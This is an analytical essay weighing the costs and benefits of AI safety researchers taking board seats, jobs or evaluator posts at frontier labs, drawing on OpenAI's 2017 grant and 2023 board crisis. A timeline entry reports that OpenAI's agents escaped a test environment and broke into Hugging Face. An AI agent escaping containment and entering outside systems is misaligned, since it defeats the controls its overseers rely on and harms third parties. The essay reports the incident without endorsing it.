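# The costs of withdrawing from frontier AI labs after the OpenAI and Anthropic controversies

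## What counts as engaging with a frontier lab, and what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people in the AI safety community, a loose network of people worried about catastrophic risk from AI, have worked closely with these companies, and a few founded one, hoping to shape how the labs handle danger. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and a series of disappointments with Anthropic followed. Part of the community concluded that close ties to labs were a mistake.

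Suppose one of these labs now offers a board seat, a contract or a job to a safety researcher who thinks the company has broken promises and is moving too fast. What is lost if she says no depends on which of the three she is offered, who would take her place, and how much she could do from outside.

### Four kinds of engagement

Engagement here means a close tie to a lab, and it comes in four kinds.

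A board seat gives its holder a vote on hiring and dismissing the chief executive, approving large transactions and, at some labs, stopping a release. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He serves on its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. On the board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, he is only a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). At Anthropic, people can also hold this kind of power as trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no equity in the company and can appoint members of its board.

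In an advisory role, an outsider can comment and make recommendations, but the lab is free to ignore her. Some of these roles are formal, such as those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 addressed their protest to both bodies and to Christiano's committee (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Other roles are little more than a standing invitation to talk. In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the labs were hearing out a team that was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results.

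A partnership with access gives information. Its fullest form is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the lab with access to models, records and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Most partnerships are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing one family of the company's internal tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six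 at OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they may see.

When a partnership is narrow, it is hard to tell an evaluator from a supplier. Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, will place researchers at OpenAI, who will report their findings mainly to OpenAI's staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It still counts as a partnership with access, but anyone weighing such an offer should ask whether the public will learn anything from it.

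Employees take part directly in a lab's work. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and resigned in autumn 2026. By his own account, which thezvi quotes, he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. The framework is OpenAI's version of a responsible scaling policy, a lab's published rules for which safeguards it must have in place if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Robinson had a more direct role than an outside assessor, who might have criticised those documents after they were written. Employees can also organise one another. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI staff signed a petition for pacing the development of frontier models. But employees have no vote, and the lab can dismiss them.

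The benefits of different ties often overlap. A director receives information that the public never sees, and a lab may listen to an employee more than to any official adviser. Each label describes the main benefit of a tie, which is also the main thing a person gives up by refusing it.

### Withdrawal, criticism and opposition

Withdrawal means declining or ending a tie of this sort. It and public criticism can each occur without the other, although people often treat them as going together. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, who then still worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it. A day earlier his colleague Mikita Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports both posts. A researcher can also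 turn down a job offer without saying anything about the company in public.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants much more criticism of the labs, a good deal of it from staff who stay. In November 2026 he attacked Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt a model's training, only one court in Washington could grant it, and it would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin asked Anthropic's staff to tell the company that the proposal was bad and to keep up the pressure, rather than to resign over it. He reasoned that many people in these companies want to do the right thing and that the companies fear losing talent. He also argued that staff should sometimes quit.

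Opposing a lab's existence is different from refusing to work with it, since a person can believe that nobody should be training these models and still agree to audit one. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the safety community's friendliness with AI companies to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties, and asked whether the community should turn hostile. He thought the case for hostility was slim. The labs paid for good safety teams and gave them the newest models, and they might agree to stopgap measures. Open hostility could also turn ordinary AI researchers against safety as a cause, and it would do the most damage to the companies that were easiest to shame, letting competitors who cared less take the lead.

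That list describes the harms of hostility toward the labs, and only some of them apply to withdrawal. A researcher who politely declines a post at OpenAI gives up access to unreleased models but need not lose the field's goodwill. A fierce critic who holds an evaluation contract may keep that access but lose the goodwill. Alexander also wrote in 2022, before nearly everything that has since soured people on the labs, so his confidence in the companies' good intentions is evidence only about that period.

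### Who would be withdrawing

The AI safety community includes the labs' own safety staff, nonprofits that test models, officials at government institutes, funders, writers and campaigners. It has no membership list, leader or policy. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

People often move between these organizations. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, the third of the dismissed researchers, had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Christiano was an OpenAI employee from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit and advised the US government's AI standards centre before returning as a director. Many also know each other socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research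 centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues that METR cannot be one.

The labs grew partly out of the same network. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, and former OpenAI safety researchers started Anthropic. Asking the safety community to leave the labs therefore partly means asking people to leave companies that they or their friends built.

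Its members also disagree. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". The next day Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He was joining OpenAI although he thought the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

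Withdrawal therefore happens one person or one organisation at a time, and the lab can usually fill the vacancy. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as experts told Reuters in a report carried by CNA, so if one nonprofit refuses, the lab can ask a more pliable one. This is why counterfactual influence, the difference a person's presence makes compared with what would have happened without it, matters so much here. The people who refuse are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the most worried refuse most often, the posts will tend to go to people who worry less.

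### A short timeline

- March 2017: Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and its director Holden Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board.
- Early 2021: A group that has left OpenAI over the winter founds Anthropic.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within five days after most of the staff threaten to leave.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resign, and journalists reveal exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticise the company.
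- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its responsible scaling policy and drops what many readers had taken for a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the most serious of several incidents that year in which labs' agents reached outside systems.
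- 8–9 September 2026: Coxon leaves Anthropic and Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- 12 September 2026: Altman matches a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed three researchers, for mishandling sensitive information by its account and for putting safety ahead of the company's interests by Balesni's.
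- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that METR's team has begun to receive its access.
- Mid-November 2026: California sues OpenAI over its safety record, and OpenAI announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on terms that several safety researchers, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), call far short of Altman's pledge.

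### The structure of the problem

The cost of withdrawal is the benefit of engagement that nobody could get any other way, minus the harm that engagement does. In symbols:

C = (B − A) − H

B is all the good that comes from the tie. A is the part of that good that would have happened anyway, because someone else would have taken the post or because outsiders could have achieved the same result through the press, the courts or legislation. H is the harm, which includes any help the person gives the lab in building dangerous systems faster, capture (when someone meant to check a lab comes to serve its interests), and lending legitimacy (making the lab look more trustworthy by association). When C is negative, refusing the tie is a gain.

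Suppose a researcher at a lab would catch ten serious faults a year, and the person the lab would hire in her place would catch eight. If she refuses the job, only two more faults a year go uncaught, although she would have caught ten herself. Those two faults have to be weighed against any harm she would do by making the models easier to sell and by lending the lab a name that reassures recruits and officials. It would not take much harm to outweigh them. If the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, her refusal would leave ten more faults uncaught, and the argument for refusing would need to be far stronger.

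For an evaluator such as METR, which can test a released model without anyone's permission, B − A is only what it learns from unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff. Restrictions on access or publication reduce that quantity but not the harm, which may grow if the public assumes that an embedded team has seen everything. Refusing one contract called an "embedded assessment" can therefore be a net loss, while refusing another with the same name is a net gain.

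Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and A is the hardest to measure because it is counterfactual. Past failures help only to the extent that they are relevant to the next offer. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was soon reinstated. This is a reason to expect less of board votes when staff and investors are on the other side, but it is very little evidence of whether an evaluator with a right to publish will find something important.

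Christiano's reasons for accepting the seat fit this scheme fairly well. He expects a significant reduction in risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", so the benefit depends on other people's conduct. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He was trying to lend the company almost no legitimacy. It is doubtful that a director can achieve this by saying so, because newspaper readers are more likely to remember that he joined than the conditions he attached.

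## What did the 2017 grant and board seat at OpenAI achieve?

Another member of the AI safety community, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board before Christiano. He took a seat in March 2017 under Open Philanthropy's three-year, $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons at the time, so readers can compare the results with what it hoped to achieve.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

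Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good on its own, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), close study of the policy problems AI might bring, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to form relationships with leading researchers and to make concern about AI risk more respectable in the field.

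The grant was much larger than any other that Open Philanthropy had recommended in this area. Open Philanthropy justified the size by arguing that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up well.

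Critics have quoted the disclosures at the foot of the page ever since. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed the page before publication. The ties had some bearing on the decision, because Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The choice of labs looks right in hindsight, but the ties would have made it very awkward for Karnofsky to conclude later that the partnership was failing.

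Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping. It seems never to have published such a review. One reader searched for one without success, and nobody who replied could point to one. Open Philanthropy also seems not to have made OpenAI another grant. It may have been disappointed, but OpenAI had also created a for-profit arm in 2019, two years into the grant, and could by then raise far larger sums from investors.

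Without a review, the public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved as a director is thin. Someone who says he debriefed Karnofsky reports that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Some defenders of the grant credit it with a greater emphasis on alignment at OpenAI. In an interview before the 2023 crisis, Karnofsky said that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had brought benefits. Nobody has named a decision that went differently because he was there, though there may have been several, since board meetings are private.

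### Who held the seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic with her brother. Karnofsky cited the potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which pieces together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Anthropic was founded early that year, so for some months an OpenAI director was married to a founder of a direct competitor.

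Helen Toner had joined the board on 8 September. She was an expert on AI policy and China at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take over his seat. A commenter on the timeline objected that the agreement had covered only three years. Karnofsky could have nominated Toner, but he could not have forced the other directors to accept her, and she could not have passed the seat on. Someone else says they asked Open Philanthropy, which confirmed that it no longer controlled a seat. Toner said in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that she was appointed because she knew about China and national security and had taken the idea of human-level AI seriously for years when few people did.

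If the agreement did lapse in March 2020, the $30 million secured Open Philanthropy a board seat for three years, and Karnofsky depended on OpenAI's goodwill for his last year and a half. The grant also helped bring Toner onto the board, because it had put Karnofsky in a position to recommend her, but OpenAI might have found her anyway, since very few people had her background.

According to New York Times reporting excerpted in Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the researchers who went on to found Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out in 2021, and left after failing. Karnofsky was probably still a director then, but how he responded is not public. He was in a very poor position to judge the request, since the people making it included his own family.

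In early 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, left in January over potential conflicts with his investments, though a commenter on Loeber's timeline, citing press reports, says Altman forced him out. Shivon Zilis, who had worked at three of Elon Musk's companies and had children with him, resigned in March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, which left a board of six: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Toner.

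### What the directors say they were not told

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, and several of the people involved testified at the trial in spring 2026. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

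McCauley joined in 2018, cautiously optimistic that a nonprofit board could resist pressure from investors. But the board could do that only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. Piedmont Exedra also reported her testimony.

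Toner had already given examples on a podcast, transcribed in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he described himself as having no financial interest in the company. He had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes several times. The directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter.

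The ChatGPT example is the most famous, but it is probably one of the weaker ones. OpenAI's staff saw the launch as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying model since March. A board does not need to hear about every preview. The claim about safety processes is more serious because the directors could not tell whether those processes worked, and Open Philanthropy had wanted its director to oversee them.

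None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, in videos that Musk's lawyers offered to the jury. But people with different interests described similar conduct. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time and now runs a rival AI company, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe this was true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that his concerns went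 back about a year.

When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

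### Five days in November 2023

The immediate trigger involved Toner's own place on the board. In October she had co-authored a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Altman complained to her about it and, by her account, then lied to other directors in late October to try to get her removed. By then, four of the six directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him.

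On Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner fired Altman on a video call. Minutes later they removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend the directors stuck to that statement. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Emmett Shear, who had replaced Murati as interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors told him their reasons.

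Altman's return still looked uncertain. In a text message shown at the trial, he asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and offered to hire any other OpenAI employee. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports that more than 90% of the staff threatened to quit. A main complaint in their letter was that the directors had not explained themselves. Sutskever changed sides. Microsoft's offer meant that the employees could leave together without giving up much, and the directors would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

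On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Toner formally resigned nine days later, writing that the dismissal had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work" (Toner 2023). A popular rumour held that they had panicked over a research breakthrough called Q*, but she has since called that "totally false".

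### What the lawyers found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents (Good Morning America, 2024). According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

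Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that WilmerHale also found the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This can be reconciled with Toner's testimony about skipped safety reviews if the directors objected that they could not rely on what Altman told them about any product, and had no particular dangerous product in mind. Toner and McCauley said roughly this in their reply. Their joint statement, which Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) carried, said that deception and "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

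The summary is hard to assess because OpenAI has never published the report behind it and the investigators answered to the board that had restored Altman. The findings about procedure are fairly reliable, since almost everyone agrees on what the directors did that week. But WilmerHale's judgement about whether Altman's conduct deserved dismissal carries less weight without the evidence behind it.

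The safety community lost influence at OpenAI after the crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for human-level AI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones they had replaced. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had disbanded both her team and the group working on controlling superhuman systems. It might have done so under the old board too, but the new board had no director from the safety community to object.

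### Did the $30 million change OpenAI's path?

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, April 2017) argued that Open Philanthropy had overpaid, whether or not its money mattered to OpenAI. Some people thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But if the money hardly mattered, Hoffman argued, OpenAI was getting something else, most obviously validation from a funder trusted by people concerned about AI risk. If the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping OpenAI grow, and Hoffman believed OpenAI was making AI more dangerous.

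Commenters immediately objected. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, given its famous founders, ample funding and choice of recruits. Hoffman replied that someone deciding where to put resources a year later would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of AI safety grants and take that as an endorsement. Another commenter pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received.

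OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending near $32 million. The grant was tiny compared with the pledges to OpenAI, but at $10 million a year it equaled nearly a third of that spending.

The person who debriefed Karnofsky, and who also went back through messages from 2016, sees essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its 2019 funding and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, the other early funders might have given more. On his account, the grant, if anything, kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer.

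A critic answered that money and luck are partly interchangeable in research. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract serious investors. A lab with no other money could run 30 experiments on the grant, giving it about a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a lab that could already afford 300, the grant would raise the chance from about 95% to 96%. The critic accepted that the effect shrinks as other funding grows, so the dispute depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere in 2018 and 2019 after a period without impressive results. A former director of Vicarious, another AI research company, replied that investors back a good story and modest milestones without waiting for a breakthrough.

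Given its founders' connections, I think OpenAI's position was much closer to the second lab's than the first's. The grant probably sped up its research slightly, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI needed the grant to survive.

The effect on recruitment could be larger. One defender of the grant, who thinks it may well be the best Open Philanthropy ever made, guesses that people with similar worries about AI who went to work at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He does not hold the grant responsible for most of those careers. Nobody has measured what fraction of those people the grant encouraged, but if it was even a small one and his guess is anywhere near right, the grant's effect on hiring outweighed anything the $30 million bought.

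### A mistake, badly defended or badly used?

Some critics conclude that Open Philanthropy should never have taken the seat. They argue that OpenAI stood to gain enormous wealth and power, so anyone should have expected it to escape oversight. Their best evidence is that the board tried to remove Altman and could not. The harshest critics want everyone who recommended the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety.

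The reversal of the chief executive's dismissal is weaker evidence against the grant than it looks. The board did dismiss him, and people betting on the outcome that weekend gave him a real chance of not returning. If he had stayed out, many of the same critics would probably be calling $30 million a bargain, so judging the grant by the reversal alone would be outcome bias. OpenAI also had no shareholders in 2017, although a nonprofit can pursue power too. The conflicts of interest are a better objection. Open Philanthropy knew about them in 2017, and four years later one of them led its representative to leave OpenAI's board.

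A different complaint is that the seat was worth having but Open Philanthropy and its allies defended it badly. They let the agreement lapse, sent a director who would have to leave, and failed to replace three other directors who left. This is partly fair, but it is not clear what they could have done. By 2019 Microsoft was investing $1 billion, and an offer of another $10 million a year would not have bought much influence. Hurd had to leave once he ran for office, because American charities may not take part in political campaigns. A divided board had to agree to any new directors.

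The safety-minded directors were not outnumbered in November 2023. Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and exactly four directors voted for it. If an ally of his had held Toner's seat, the vote would have tied. If the three directors who had left had all stayed, the four would have needed a fifth vote out of nine, perhaps from Zilis, who testified to her own doubts about Altman's candour. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. Four votes would still have been a majority of seven, but another experienced director might have talked the others out of it or made them prepare better.

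The events of that November best fit the view that the board had a useful power and used it badly. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without preparing OpenAI's staff or its largest investor, and then declined to say why. Some of the examples that Toner gave in 2024, such as the undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund, would have been easy to understand in 2023, when employees were asking for that kind of explanation.

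The directors had reasons for their secrecy. Altman was already trying to remove Toner, and with advance warning he might have broken their majority by winning over just one of the four. Toner has also said that she is still bound by confidentiality as a former director. She could not have published everything she knew, but that hardly explains why the directors told the staff nothing. Even a full explanation might not have been enough, because employees owned stakes that could make them rich and Microsoft had made leaving easy.

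The directors may have had their best chance earlier in 2023, when the board approved a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Zilis testified that she voted for it, and Toner and McCauley were directors that year. If the board was already worried about its control over Altman, it could have asked for guarantees before agreeing, while Microsoft and Altman both needed its vote. By November, Microsoft and Altman had the contract, and Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

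## Is fear of blame driving people away from the labs?

OpenAI's directors could have bargained harder and explained themselves better, but many people in the safety community drew the broader lesson that nobody worried about AI risk should have been on the board. Fear of blame may explain this. Critics still hold the outcome against Karnofsky and Toner, who took seats on OpenAI's board, but hardly anyone criticises people for turning a seat down. If this fear is keeping people away from the labs, some of them are refusing offers they privately think are worth taking.

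There has been much less withdrawal from the labs than the question suggests. Some people have pulled back from OpenAI in particular, but safety researchers are still joining labs, and several outside groups moved closer to them in 2026. Most of those who pulled back said they distrusted the company or thought its work was dangerous. Fear of blame may still affect some decisions, especially those of funders and other organisations with a reputation to protect, but there is little direct evidence of it.

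### The fight over the 80,000 Hours job board

The best-documented case of pulling back involves the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose job board helps many newcomers find their first post in AI safety. In July 2024, two months after Sutskever and Leike resigned, a member of the community publicly asked it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The critic thought the company had been manipulative and reckless, and pointed out that two waves of safety researchers had already left. The critic conceded that some individuals with a clear plan might still do good there, and that the community should keep some kind of diplomatic relationship with OpenAI. But the critic argued that a public job board would send in people who did not know what they were getting into.

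The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. After the previous month's news stories, 80,000 Hours had stopped listing OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and kept only those in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. As recently as February 2024, an 80,000 Hours staff member had written that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers.

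80,000 Hours also rewrote its guide to working at frontier labs that year, because events had made it more worried about the labs. Its overall verdict was "it's complicated". It told readers to avoid work whose main effect was to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, but still recommended some safety and security jobs.

The news about OpenAI contributed more to these changes than the critics did. One critic emailed 80,000 Hours in May 2023 and complained publicly in February 2024, and says the public complaint got one listing removed. 80,000 Hours made the larger cut after the resignations and the reports about exit agreements, but before the post that asked for a complete ban.

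Some critics blamed 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI. The manager of its job board said that a listing was not an endorsement, and others replied that readers would take it as one. One organiser of local AI safety groups considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it added warnings. Another participant, who thought the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI, still worried that such threats would push 80,000 Hours into defending itself instead of thinking aloud. The organisation kept its remaining OpenAI listings, so the threat of blame was not enough to make it withdraw completely.

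### How far withdrawal has gone

Organisations that refuse all ties to labs on principle are hard to find, but some individuals want a complete break. One participant in the job board dispute hoped to get every frontier lab banned eventually and to persuade talented young people not to train for technical AI work. Coxon also withdrew, resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 and citing the danger of the work.

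Other people distinguish between labs. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* had talked to staff at several of them and concluded that there was no hope of changing OpenAI's culture, but thought that Anthropic's might be worth investing in and that DeepMind's leaders were at least roughly in the right place. Leike seems to have made a similar distinction. He left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and went to Anthropic, another frontier lab (Fortune, 2025).

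One sceptic thinks many researchers who might have helped with alignment have joined whichever lab had the most reassuring brand at the time, formerly OpenAI and now Anthropic. If so, disappointment with one lab mostly moves people to another.

Figures from training programmes also suggest that people are still joining the labs. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave about the same percentage, when the programme had trained 446 people. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, and the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* recruited mentors from all three companies. Anthropic also runs a safety research fellowship.

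These numbers lump the labs together with nonprofits and government bodies, so MATS alumni could have been shifting from labs to nonprofits for years without changing the 80%. One person went through more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships by hand to begin finding out where their alumni end up. Refusals are even harder to count, because researchers who turn down a job at OpenAI usually tell only their friends.

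There are some signs that MATS alumni have become more willing to work on AI capabilities, the lab work that the safety community most often objects to. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable, a ratio of about 35 to 1. A MATS representative has since put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among alumni at 8 to 1. The two figures may not count the same kinds of jobs, but they show no sign of a retreat from capabilities work.

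The events of autumn 2026 also suggest that fear of blame is not driving people away from the labs. Christiano joined OpenAI's board, and METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all agreed to work inside labs. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had stayed at the company and criticised it.

We can't take everyone's stated reasons at face value, because few people announce that they turned something down to protect themselves. After the 2023 crisis, some members of the community worried openly about reputation. One thought that, for anyone who does not expect advanced AI soon, the main harm was to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible to which many AI safety funders and researchers belong. But this person was describing harm to the movement and did not admit to refusing a job.

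### Why a bad ending makes a decision look worse

Fear of blame is a bigger problem because people get blamed even for good decisions that turn out badly. This is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated the bias in five experiments.

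In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students read this case at two separate points, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. They rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

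Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

Twenty students is a very small sample, and some of them remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64, though this estimate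 is much less precise.

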